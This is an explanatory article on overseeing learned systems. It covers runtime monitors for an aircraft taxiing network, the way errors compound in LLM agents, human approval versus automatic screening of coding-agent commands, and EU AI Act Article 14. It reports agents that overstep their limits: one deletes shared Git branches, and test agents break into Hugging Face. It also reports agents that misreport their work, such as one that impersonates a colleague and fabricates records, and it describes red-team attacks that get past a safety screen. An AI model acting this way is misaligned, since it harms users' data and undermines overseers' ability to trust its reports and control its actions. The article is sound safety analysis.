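| Monitor | What it does | Role |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Estimates position from measured velocity | Preferred |
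| Conventional computer vision | Finds the painted line with handwritten rules | Takes over if GPS is missing or less accurate |
| Inertial sensors | Estimate position from measured acceleration | Last resort |
| Confidence | Checks whether the picture resembles the training data | Helps decide when to resume after a slowdown or stop |

The monitors have different weaknesses. Computer vision may fail in the same glare as the network, while GPS would not. Inertial sensors work in any light but drift quickly. If the measured acceleration is wrong by 0.01 metres per second squared, the estimated position is off by 4.5 metres after 30 seconds.

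To test the design, the company trained one network only on morning pictures and ran it at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon pictures and ran it at noon. The monitor intervened in both cases. According to Assured Autonomy, a site for the American military research programme that funded the work, the demonstration used Boeing's taxi platform. Cofer gives no figures for how often the monitor stopped the aircraft needlessly, and the test was easy for the monitor because the gaps in the networks' training were so crude.

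GPS may be accurate enough to check the network but not to replace it. Staying within 1.5 metres of a line takes a good position estimate, while detecting that an aircraft is heading for an edge 10 metres away takes only a rough one. Cofer raises the harder question of whether the monitor and the fallback can be simpler than the component they guard. They can for taxiing, but for a car in heavy traffic, a monitor that can reliably tell whether the road ahead is clear might be as complicated as the driving software.

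### When to switch

The monitor has to act while the fallback can still prevent the accident. For an aircraft that must stop before the edge, the calculation takes two steps:

distance to stop = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking)

sideways drift = distance to stop × sin(heading error)

Katz and colleagues' aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second, with an edge 10 metres to either side of the centreline. If its brakes take 1 second to act and then slow it by 1 metre per second squared, it needs 17.5 metres to stop. If it is also pointing 10 degrees towards the edge, it drifts about 3 metres sideways in that distance, so braking must start by about 7 metres from the centreline. A monitor that triggered the brakes at 9 metres would stop the aircraft in the grass, even if every part worked perfectly.

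The switching rule therefore uses a predicted position:

halt if current offset + sideways drift while stopping + margin for the monitor's error ≥ 10 metres

Cofer's design likewise predicts where the aircraft would stop. For a fallback that steers or flies, the general rule is to leave the learned controller in charge only if the fallback could still recover after that controller's worst possible next command.

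The margin costs something. Suppose the monitor's estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The table compares an aircraft at the last recoverable position with one that has drifted 3 metres and would correct itself:

| Halt when the monitor reads | Chance of missing the aircraft at 7 metres | Chance of needlessly halting the aircraft at 3 metres |
|---|---|---|
| 4 metres | 0.1 percent | 16 percent |
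| 5 metres | 2 percent | 2 percent |
| 6 metres | 16 percent | 0.1 percent |

These probabilities are for a single reading. Deciding when to switch away from the learned controller involves the same trade-off between misses and false alarms that Uber faced with its brakes. Switching too late risks losing the aircraft, but switching too early wastes the learned controller, and an aircraft that keeps stopping on a runway is a hazard to others.

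A more accurate monitor, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, would reduce both errors at the 5-metre threshold to about 0.003 percent. Slowing down helps too. At half the speed, the aircraft needs less than 6 metres to stop, so the last recoverable position moves out to 9 metres, and a 6-metre threshold gives a 0.1 percent chance of either error. This is why Cofer's system can order the aircraft to slow before ordering it to halt. Slowing also gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates.

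The system also needs a rule for switching back. If it halts at 6 metres and resumes at 5.9, small errors in the monitor could make it stop and start repeatedly. Engineers can prevent this by requiring a much smaller offset before the learned controller resumes.

Newer designs adjust the learned controller's commands more finely. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) tests one in simulated taxiing. The design uses a set of positions that contains the aircraft's true position with a chosen probability, rather than a single estimate, and allows a steering command only if it is safe for every position in the set. When the network is uncertain, the set grows and fewer commands are allowed.

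*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) takes a related idea to the VISTA F-16, a jet that the United States uses for flight experiments. Its safety filter uses a control barrier function, h, which is positive when the aircraft is safe and zero at the boundary. The filter changes a command only as much as it must to satisfy this condition:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

If h is the distance to a boundary and α is 0.2 per second, the aircraft may approach at up to 1 metre per second when it is 5 metres away, but only 0.2 metres per second when it is 1 metre away. The aircraft therefore slows smoothly, with no sudden handover. But the filter needs a correct measurement of h, so it cannot make up for a wrong position estimate.

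### Tests on a real aircraft

Boeing has since tested automated taxiing with a real Cessna Caravan at NASA's Ames Research Center in California. According to Boeing (2025), more than 10 percent of deaths in commercial aviation come from ground operations, including taxiing. Engineers in a trailer sent typed taxi instructions to the aircraft. The pilots confirmed the instructions, then either steered by hand or let the automatic system steer.

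Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that the system used machine learning and the tests were part of a project with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Boeing says that, as in TaxiNet, a learned part recognises objects and markings, and a separate part controls the steering, thrust and brakes. In June 2025 the company was still analysing the data, and it gave no error rates. The tests show that the system can steer a real aircraft, but not how often it would fail.

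Boeing compares automatic taxiing to an autopilot, with pilots who "constantly monitor" the aircraft and its surroundings. This reliance on monitoring raises the control problem again. In the example above, an aircraft that turns 10 degrees off course at the centreline reaches the last recoverable position in about 8 seconds. A pilot looking out of the window could easily stop it in that time, but one reading a checklist might not.

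### What regulators will accept

Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, developers have to show that a program does what its requirements state and nothing else. They trace each piece of code to a requirement and check that their tests run all of the code. This method works poorly for a neural network. Its code is mostly repeated arithmetic, which a few tests can run completely, while its behaviour comes mainly from its training data, as Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) note in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, an industry white paper.

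EASA is writing rules to fill the gap. It grades AI from Level 0, which only processes information, to Level 3, which may operate with little or no human intervention. A taxiing system under a pilot's supervision seems to belong at Level 2, where the AI acts automatically under human oversight. EASA's 2024 guidance includes Boeing's system as a worked example.

In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal conditions, and how the operator will detect declining performance after the system enters service. Both are the right questions to ask about a pilot supervising TaxiNet.

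EASA is still writing its rules for AI in aviation. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, partly in response to the European Union's AI Act. In June 2026 it published draft guidance that adds Level 3 systems and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. EASA (2026) took comments on the draft until 12 August. The next month, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency was moving towards separate requirements for each area of aviation.

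The industry's own standard for machine learning, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is also late. In August 2025 SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), the two bodies writing it, aimed to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives a target of 31 December 2026 and still lists the document as a draft, with supporting material due in mid-2027.

EASA wants the amount of evidence to depend on how much an operator relies on the AI. For software tools used by approved aviation organisations, it says a tool may not need its own qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If regulators applied the same reasoning to systems on board aircraft, a network with an independent monitor would need less evidence than one that steered unchecked. The developer would then have to provide stronger evidence for the monitor, including the distance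 in metres between the point where it switches and the last position from which the aircraft can recover.

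## Software agents: approving each step or letting the system run

A software agent may edit files, send messages and spend money within the same hour, and no single measurement shows whether it is on course. A taxiing aircraft is easier to monitor because its distance from the centreline shows how close it is to the runway's edge. Developers at first had a person approve each of an agent's actions. Many now let the agent run and have a second model screen what it does.

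An agent is a language model that other software connects to tools and runs repeatedly until a task is finished. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, describe the basic loop, in which the model chooses a step, calls a tool (to search the web or run a command, for example), reads the result and uses it to choose the next step. The surrounding software, known as the harness, keeps a record of the run, passes the model's requests to the tools and holds back any requests that need permission.

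Each new step depends on that record, so an error in it can cause mistakes in every later step. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored. The agent instead renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to another colleague, Mike Chen, but addressed him as Alex. From then on, its record falsely showed that it had asked Alex. It reported 81 times that it was waiting for his reply, until the run ended after 22 minutes.

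### One error in a hundred steps

If every step must be right, and each is right with probability p regardless of the others, the chance of an error-free run of N steps is p^N. For a 1 percent chance of error at each of 100 steps:

0.99^100 = 0.37

If an agent has a 1 percent chance of error at each step, independent of the other steps, only about 37 percent of its 100-step runs will be free of error, and just under half of its 69-step runs will be. To complete 100 steps without error 90 percent of the time, the agent could make only about one error in 950 steps.

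In practice, one wrong step makes the next more likely to be wrong, so errors are not independent. Wang and colleagues cite a coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5 percent of the time overall, but only 57.2 percent after a failed edit. Harder tasks could explain part of that gap, since they cause both the first failure and the next. But Wang and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a model's accuracy fell after researchers put wrong answers into its record.

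When errors cluster, more runs are free of errors, but the others contain many. If a new error starts at only 1 step in 1,000 but also spoils the next nine steps, about 1 percent of steps are still wrong on average, yet 90 percent of 100-step runs contain no wrong steps. The remaining runs typically contain ten wrong steps each.

Recovery changes the figure too. If the agent notices and repairs four errors in five before they do any harm, the chance that a 100-step run ends without an unrepaired error is:

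(1 − 0.01 × 0.2)^100 = 0.82

Wang and colleagues use a slightly more detailed model, in which an error occurs at 3 percent of steps and, until it is corrected, has a 5 percent chance per step of causing an irreversible failure. Without recovery, about 10 percent of runs avoid such a failure for 100 steps. If the agent has a 25 percent chance of recovering at each step, about 60 percent do, so noticing errors can matter as much as avoiding them.

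### Where errors enter and which checks reach them

Wang and colleagues then studied how errors develop in practice, using 95 failed runs from two public collections, mostly of teams of agents answering research questions. They had a language model read each run in full and record where the earliest relevant error entered, how it spread, and whether anything in the run contradicted it.

The errors typically occurred early, 18 percent of the way through a run, and usually became visible only after another two thirds of it. Wrong decisions made with adequate information accounted for 42 percent of the errors. Another 26 percent were fabrications, such as a reported lookup that no agent had performed.

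In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. The agents acted on it in only 7. In 19 others, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. For example, one noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Agents often changed their next action after a problem, but this did not fully remove the original error in any run. An agent stuck in a loop would make a new plan from the same false assumption and end up in another loop.

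The study also judged which checks could have observed the error and acted on it:

| Check | Share of failed runs it could have reached |
|---|---|
| A separate model that reads the evidence the agent did not use | 74 percent |
| A fixed statement of the task and its limits, agreed at the start | 67 percent |
| Checking assumptions against the real files or web pages before acting | 43 percent |
| A rule that stops an agent that is making no progress | 40 percent |
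| A recorded source for every stored fact | 38 percent |
| Review by a person | 33 percent |

Rolling the agent back to just before the error would have been enough to fix 35 runs. In most of the others, the error came from the plan or the instructions, so the agent would have repeated it.

These percentages are estimates of what a check could have reached, because nobody reran the agents with the checks in place. No person has systematically verified the model's annotations, although its choice of starting point was within one step of an earlier human label in 59 percent of the runs that had one. The study also covers only failed runs. Successful runs may also contain plenty of ignored evidence, and if they do, a separate model that flagged all of it would raise many false alarms. The runs come from collections published in 2025, so current agents may make fewer of these mistakes.

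A separate model adds little if it and the agent rely on the same outdated web page, just as a second speech recogniser adds little if it makes the same errors as the first.

### Who authorises an action and whether it can be undone

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, sort agents by the role left to the person, whereas Sheridan and Verplank's older scale followed a single decision:

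| Level | The person's role | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Carries out a specific sub-task on command |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work; the person can take over at any point |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and pauses to ask for direction |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone and asks only if it is stuck or an action is risky |
| 5 | Observer | Does everything; the person can read its logs and switch it off |

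Developers choose an agent's level of autonomy, and even a very capable agent can be at Level 1. For Level 4, Feng and colleagues list the open problem of how to keep people from losing interest and giving "meaningless approvals".

The levels do not show how much damage an action could do. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, point out that whether someone can undo an action depends on the action itself, not on who authorised it. A manager's approval does not make a payment easier to get back, and a person can still undo an agent's unapproved edit to a draft. Safin and Balta therefore grade agents separately by what their tools can do, from reading supplied text to making final submissions and payments.

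Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, make a similar distinction at the oil company ExxonMobil. A coding agent's changes to a version-controlled program count as reversible because the earlier version is still there, but commands to a chemical plant do not. The company may therefore allow an agent less autonomy than the agent is capable of using.

This suggests requiring approval only for actions that are hard to undo. Developers can also make some of these actions reversible through what Safin and Balta call write staging. The agent prepares a filing or a database change as a draft, which takes effect only when someone releases it.

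An agent's actions are harder to undo once they have affected outside systems. Restoring the agent's memory to an earlier point does not recall an email it has sent, and the restored agent may send it again. In one test that Wang and colleagues cite, agents that retried an action after its confirmation was lost duplicated its effects in 53 percent of trials. In another, duplicates fell from 28 percent to 4 percent when each change carried a unique identifier that let the receiving service recognise repeats.

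### Ninety-seven approvals in a hundred

Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked its user before running most commands or changing files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of these requests but reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent presents before starting work.

A high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped reading. If only 1 command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9 percent. People may also reject a plan simply because they prefer another design. A catch trial, like those used with radiologists, measures attention more directly.

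Anthropic commissioned such a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the text of one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Early in a session they caught about 17 percent of the planted commands, but after 50 or more requests they caught about 5 percent. Anthropic's automatic screening blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Its published totals give this breakdown:

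| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Screening blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Screening allowed | 6 | 110 |

The testers refused 15 percent of the commands that the screening blocked but only 5 percent of those it let through. The 5 percent is imprecise because it represents only six refusals, but it suggests that a person would add little as a second check after the screening. Together the two would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the screening alone.

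Anthropic has a commercial interest in longer runs with fewer interruptions. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and people whose own files were at stake might read more carefully. The artificial setting is a weaker explanation for the decline within a session, because it was the same for early and late requests. Research on automation complacency would predict such a decline when nearly every request is harmless.

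Many users had already stopped approving each action. By Anthropic's count, 62 percent had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about commands. Experience seems to make this more likely. According to jc-aiwiki, a website that summarises an earlier Anthropic study, new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent.

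The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9 percent compared with 5 percent for beginners. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes them stepping in when something looked unusual. The higher rate does not show that experienced users catch more mistakes, although they may have become better at spotting trouble. Someone who approves every action can refuse one without interrupting the agent, while someone who lets the agent run has to interrupt it.

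### What automatic screening misses

In August 2026 Anthropic made screening of the agent's actions the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the original design. Edits within the project folder and actions that only read data go ahead without screening. For most other actions, a second model makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking, then looks more carefully at anything it has flagged. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation might lead it to allow something dangerous.

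In the original tests, the quick decision alone blocked 8.5 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 6.6 percent of dangerous actions. Adding the second stage cut needless blocks to 0.4 percent but raised misses to 17 percent. A false alarm does little harm, because the agent can usually find another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness passes the decision to the user.

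The 17 percent figure comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the screening model correctly identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) may not intend to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the model's instructions, but the drawbacks of every version outweighed the benefits.

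Miss rates in other tests vary widely. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, wrote attacks to get past the screening, and Anthropic responded with changes that cut the miss rate from 12 percent to 7. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an outside test of 128 ambiguous situations in which the screening missed 81 percent of the dangerous actions, many of them edits to files it does not check. An openly destructive command is easier to recognise than an ordinary one that exceeds what the user wanted, so a miss rate is hard to interpret without a description of the test cases.

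Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with screening. However, users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

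### "Clean up old branches"

An accident from Anthropic's internal incident log shows how an agent can delete data while every command works as intended. It involved Git, the standard system for tracking versions of a program. Programmers keep separate lines of work in branches, some on their own computers and some on a shared server where colleagues rely on them. In the company's account, events went like this:

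1. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches".
2. The agent listed the branches on the shared server.
3. It wrote a pattern to select the names it would treat as old.
4. It deleted the branches that matched.

The agent made its mistake at the second step, when it assumed the request covered the shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Listing branches changes nothing, so a reviewer would have had no reason to object, and by the last step the command included the wrong interpretation. In Wang and colleagues' failed runs, too, an early decision causes damage much later.

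Asking permission for the deletion might not have helped. A request that displays a command with a search pattern does not show which branches will be deleted, and a tired user could easily mistake it for the tidying they had asked for. A request that listed each branch by name, with its owner and the date of its last change, would let the user check what was about to be deleted. The agent could also have asked at the start whether the shared server was included.

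This kind of accident is less serious than many others because work deleted from Git often survives for a time on the server or in a colleague's copy. Somebody still has to notice the loss before those copies disappear. Anthropic does not say how many branches the agent deleted or whether anyone restored them.

The company says its screening would now block the deletion, because the request was vague and the action destructive. In another internal case, the screening stopped an agent that was about to shut down processes across roughly 2,000 parts of a computing cluster and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. But the screening model is most often wrong about consent when a destructive action follows a vague request, so some accidents of this kind will probably still happen.

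### What human review costs

Many companies avoid the problem by keeping runs short. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed people working on 86 agents in real or trial use. Of the 60 who answered a question about steps, 68 percent said their agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. If each step independently has a 1 percent chance of error, a ten-step run is error-free about 90 percent of the time.

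The teams said they gave up some capability to keep their agents reliable. Sixteen of the 20 set the sequence of work in advance, and one team's agent could only read data and write bug reports for engineers to act on. The survey closed in October 2025. According to jc-aiwiki, the longest stretches of unattended work in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between that month and January 2026, though a typical one still lasted about 45 seconds.

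A company can also let the agent finish and have a person review only the doubtful results. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, calculated how much review this takes. They gave 16 systems 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient's kidneys had failed soon after a scan. Each system stated its confidence in its answer, and answers below a threshold went to a reviewer:

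reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × accuracy of reviewers

Two of the systems were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8 and 72.5 percent. To reach a reliability of 76 percent, the first needed a person to review 39.2 percent of its answers and the second 29.6 percent. If each review costs $20, reviewing the first system's answers costs $19,200 more over 10,000 cases.

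The difference comes from how well each system's confidence identified its wrong answers. Chatrath and colleagues chose each threshold to reach 81 percent on half of the cases, leaving a margin for bad luck, and then tested it on the other half. If confidence had carried no information, the first system would have needed this much review:

(0.81 − 0.728) / (0.90 − 0.728) = 0.48

By the same calculation, the second system would have needed 49 percent. Its confidence therefore reduced the review needed by about 19 percentage points, more than twice the reduction from the first system's. A buyer who compared only the systems' accuracy would have missed this difference.

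The 0.90 in the formula is an assumed reviewer accuracy of 90 percent; no reviewer took part. A clinician closely examining one doubtful case should do much better than a programmer approving a fiftieth command, but 90 percent may still be too high. If reviewers were right only 80 percent of the time, accuracy could not reach 81 percent even if they reviewed every answer. If their accuracy falls as their workload grows, sending them more cases could make the results worse.

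### Stopping an agent that is already running

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

If an agent acts every two seconds and takes 35 seconds to stop after someone gives the order, it would take about 17 more actions, and a single command can delete a folder. But an error can go unnoticed for much longer before anyone gives that order. Suppose a one-hour run had steps of equal length and followed the typical pattern in the failures Wang and colleagues describe. The error would enter after about 11 minutes and stay hidden for another 40. Stopping the agent instantly would save only about half a minute, whereas holding every deletion in a queue for an hour would leave time to cancel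 it.

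## The European Union's rule that a person must be able to oversee and stop the system

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, will soon require companies to design "high-risk" systems so that people can effectively oversee and stop them while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse.

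The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, such as a hospital or an employer, which uses it. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to put in place, or do both. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the overseers must be able to:

1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
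2. remain aware of automation bias
3. interpret the output correctly
4. decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
5. intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Each applies only "as appropriate and proportionate". The mention of a safe state matters for a device such as an automatic insulin pump, because simply switching it off could endanger the patient. The European Commission's *Article 26* separately requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

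The second ability, staying aware of automation bias, is the weakest protection because an overseer can know all about the bias and still be subject to it. In experiments, even very experienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions.

### Two people for every match

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a street camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

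How much the second person adds depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 30 percent of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both confirm only 9 percent. But suppose instead that 20 percent of false matches are lookalikes who fool everyone, and each reviewer independently confirms one in eight of the rest. Each still confirms 30 percent, but now both confirm 21 percent:

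0.20 + 0.80 × (1/8)² ≈ 0.21

Two overseers may also rely on each other. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) found a similar risk when they mapped the oversight of a hiring system, where responsibility could blur between two designated overseers. The word "separately" in Article 14 should help, provided neither overseer knows what the other decided.

The rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. In those fields, a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

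### Which systems, and from when

A system is high-risk if it falls into one of two groups. The first is systems used in the eight sensitive areas listed in Annex III of the Act, including education, employment and the administration of justice. The second is systems that are products already covered by European safety laws, or safety components of such products, if the product needs an outside assessment.

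The second group has a further division that excludes much of what people think of as dangerous machinery. *Annex I* lists the product laws in two sections. Article 14 applies to products in Section A, such as medical devices, lifts and toys. It does not apply directly to those in Section B, such as cars, trains and drones. Lawmakers intend to write matching requirements into the separate laws for those products "in due course". For systems like those in the earlier cases, the result is roughly this:

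| System | Does Article 14 apply? |
|---|---|
| Software that reads mammograms | Yes, if it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment |
| AI scribe | Only if it counts as such a device |
| Driver assistance or a driverless car | Not directly; vehicle law governs it |
| Learned taxiing system for aircraft | Not directly; the European Commission must consider the Act's requirements when it writes aviation rules |
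| Coding agent | Usually not |

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, note that most agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk ones. They also think the Act's oversight duties suit agents badly, since people build agents to work largely without human involvement. They describe a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine and lost money over a month, partly by selling metal cubes below cost and granting discounts to staff who asked. The losses came from a long series of decisions, so being able to reverse any one of them would have helped little.

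Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), an amendment passed that July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for products. It also moved industrial machinery from Section A to Section B. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equal protection. In those cases, parts of the Act, possibly including Article 14, need not apply in full even to Section A products.

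If a company has lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can generally keep selling that model without meeting the new rules until it significantly changes the design. How long older systems stay exempt will depend largely on whether regulators treat retraining a network as such a change, since retraining can alter its errors without altering anything a buyer can see.

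### Standards that are still missing

Lawmakers postponed the rules partly because the technical standards were late. The standards matter because Article 14 is so general. A company that follows a harmonised European standard, meaning one the Commission has accepted for this purpose, is presumed to comply with the law. Without such a standard, the company has to work out for itself what effective oversight means. AESIA, Spain's supervisory agency for AI, has written a guideline on Article 14 to help.

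ISO/IEC TS 8200, an international technical specification published in 2024, already covers the controllability of automated AI systems. It deals with how a controller can observe a system's state and change it, how control passes from one party to another and what resources the transfer uses, and how to test all of this. It therefore addresses the engineering of a handover more directly than Article 14 does. But it is voluntary, and following it does not give a company the presumption of conformity that a harmonised European standard would.

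### Meaningful human control

People who write about autonomous weapons have argued over a similar requirement for more than a decade, usually under the name "meaningful human control". *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the term to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36. By 2014 the term was central to United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons.

The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude token control. A soldier who presses a button to fire whenever a light comes on takes part in the decision but cannot judge whether it is right. The countries in those talks broadly accept the aim but have not agreed on a definition, and the United States has criticised the term as subjective.

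The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to make the idea of "meaningful human control" more precise in 2018. They drew on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which a person controls an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and that the person accepts as their own. For a weapon, this means roughly that it should hold fire when there is a good reason to, such as civilians entering the area, and that somebody should be answerable for how it behaves.

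Neither condition requires anyone to watch the weapon constantly, so people could have meaningful control over a system too fast to supervise, through its design and the decision to use it. Article 14 is narrower in this respect, because it concerns what particular people can do while the system is running.

### Green's objection

Ben Green, a technology-policy scholar, thinks rules like this can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policy documents from around the world that relied on people to oversee government algorithms.

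His first argument is that people cannot do what the policies require, because they follow wrong outputs and overrule correct ones. Remedies such as training and confidence scores have helped in some studies but not in others. Officials also often bring in an algorithm because they think human judgement is poor, then appoint a human to correct the algorithm. Bainbridge saw much the same irony in process plants.

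Green's second argument is that promising human oversight makes flawed systems easier to justify. An agency can answer doubts about an algorithm by pointing to the person who checks its decisions, even if nobody has tested whether that person catches errors. The overseer is also an easy person to blame if something goes wrong. In Tempe, prosecutors charged only the operator. Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, agencies should have to produce evidence that people can oversee it and let the public review that evidence.

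The first argument is well supported but does not hold in every case. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied child-welfare call workers in Allegheny County, where a fault had produced some wrong risk scores. The workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. Unlike a driver in fog or a doctor without a recording, they could check the score against other information about the family.

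### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, try to say what separates such cases. They argue that an overseer is effective only if four conditions hold:

| Condition | Meaning | Closest part of Article 14 | A case that falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The overseer can change what happens | Reversing outputs; stopping the system | An alert 0.2 seconds before impact |
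| Epistemic access | The overseer knows enough about the risk and how to reduce it | Understanding limits; interpreting outputs | A doctor checking a note after the clinic has deleted the recording |
| Self-control | The overseer can choose an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive | Awareness of automation bias | A tester approving a dangerous command after 50 harmless ones |
| Fitting intentions | The overseer wants to reduce the risk | Almost nothing | A recruiter who must correct unfair rankings but is also under orders to invite only the top candidates |

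The first three conditions are also the ones Sterz and colleagues require for moral responsibility, and their idea of self-control comes from Fischer and Ravizza. This partly answers Green's worry about scapegoats. If an employer puts someone in a job where they cannot know about a failure or act on it in time, that person is not morally responsible for failing to prevent it.

Article 14 also has gaps when judged by the four conditions. It covers understanding a system's output but not its input, even though a reviewer who doesn't know that a scan was blurred may accept a confident answer about it. It mentions automation bias but not exhaustion or other biases. It also mixes specific requirements, such as a stop button, with vague ones, such as a proper understanding of the system's limits.

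The conditions describe what successful oversight would require, so they do not refute Green's claim that people often cannot provide it. Sterz and colleagues also leave open how much of each condition is enough, but their conditions make it possible to tell in advance that some oversight will fail. For example, if a job is so dull that an ordinary person's mind wanders, giving the overseer more authority will not make the oversight effective.

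Gaube and colleagues' framework builds on these conditions and addresses part of the problem by dividing the work among people in different roles. A radiologist might correct a single report, a developer might look for patterns across thousands of reports and retrain the system, and a compliance officer might demand changes. California's ban on Waymo's freeway driving was an intervention of the last kind, and it did not depend on anyone spotting an individual error in time.

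For each of these layers, the framework covers whether overseers have the right information, notice it, interpret it correctly, are able to act, and have a workable action available. The researchers made this into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. It helped them find unclear responsibilities, but they did not test whether it reduced harm. They accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of many interacting agents, which may need built-in limits instead.

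### What a provider would have to measure

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, a list of things the overseer is able to do proves little. A provider would need figures such as these:

| Question | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Do overseers notice errors? | Share of planted errors they catch, for each kind of error, after weeks of ordinary use |
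| Do they leave correct outputs alone? | Share of correct outputs they overrule |
| Do they have time? | Time from the start of a fault until the correction takes effect, compared with the time to harm |
| Does stopping work? | Share of stops that end in a safe state |
| Does oversight help overall? | Harm in comparable cases with and without an overseer |

The second measurement is easy to forget. Ignoring differences in severity, the benefit of an overseer is:

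errors prevented = system's errors × share caught − correct outputs × share wrongly overruled

A human reviewer might have every ability listed in Article 14 and still make a system's decisions less accurate. Suppose a system decides 10,000 benefit applications and gets 200 wrong. A reviewer catches 30 percent of those errors, which prevents 60, but also overrules 1 percent of the 9,800 correct decisions, which adds 98 and brings the total to 238. At that catch rate, the reviewer reduces errors only if they overrule fewer than about 0.6 percent of the correct decisions.

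A provider cannot measure all of this alone, because the overseers work for the deployer. A reviewer who catches most errors at 20 cases a day may catch few at 200. The provider could test oversight at several workloads and state a maximum in its instructions, which deployers must already follow.

Article 14 contains no measure or threshold. But Article 9 of the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires providers to test high-risk systems before selling them, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". The tests must cover compliance with the requirements for such systems, including Article 14, so providers must do some testing of oversight. The Act leaves the choice of metrics largely to the provider, who could test whether the stop button works and whether users understand the manual without finding out how many errors those users miss.

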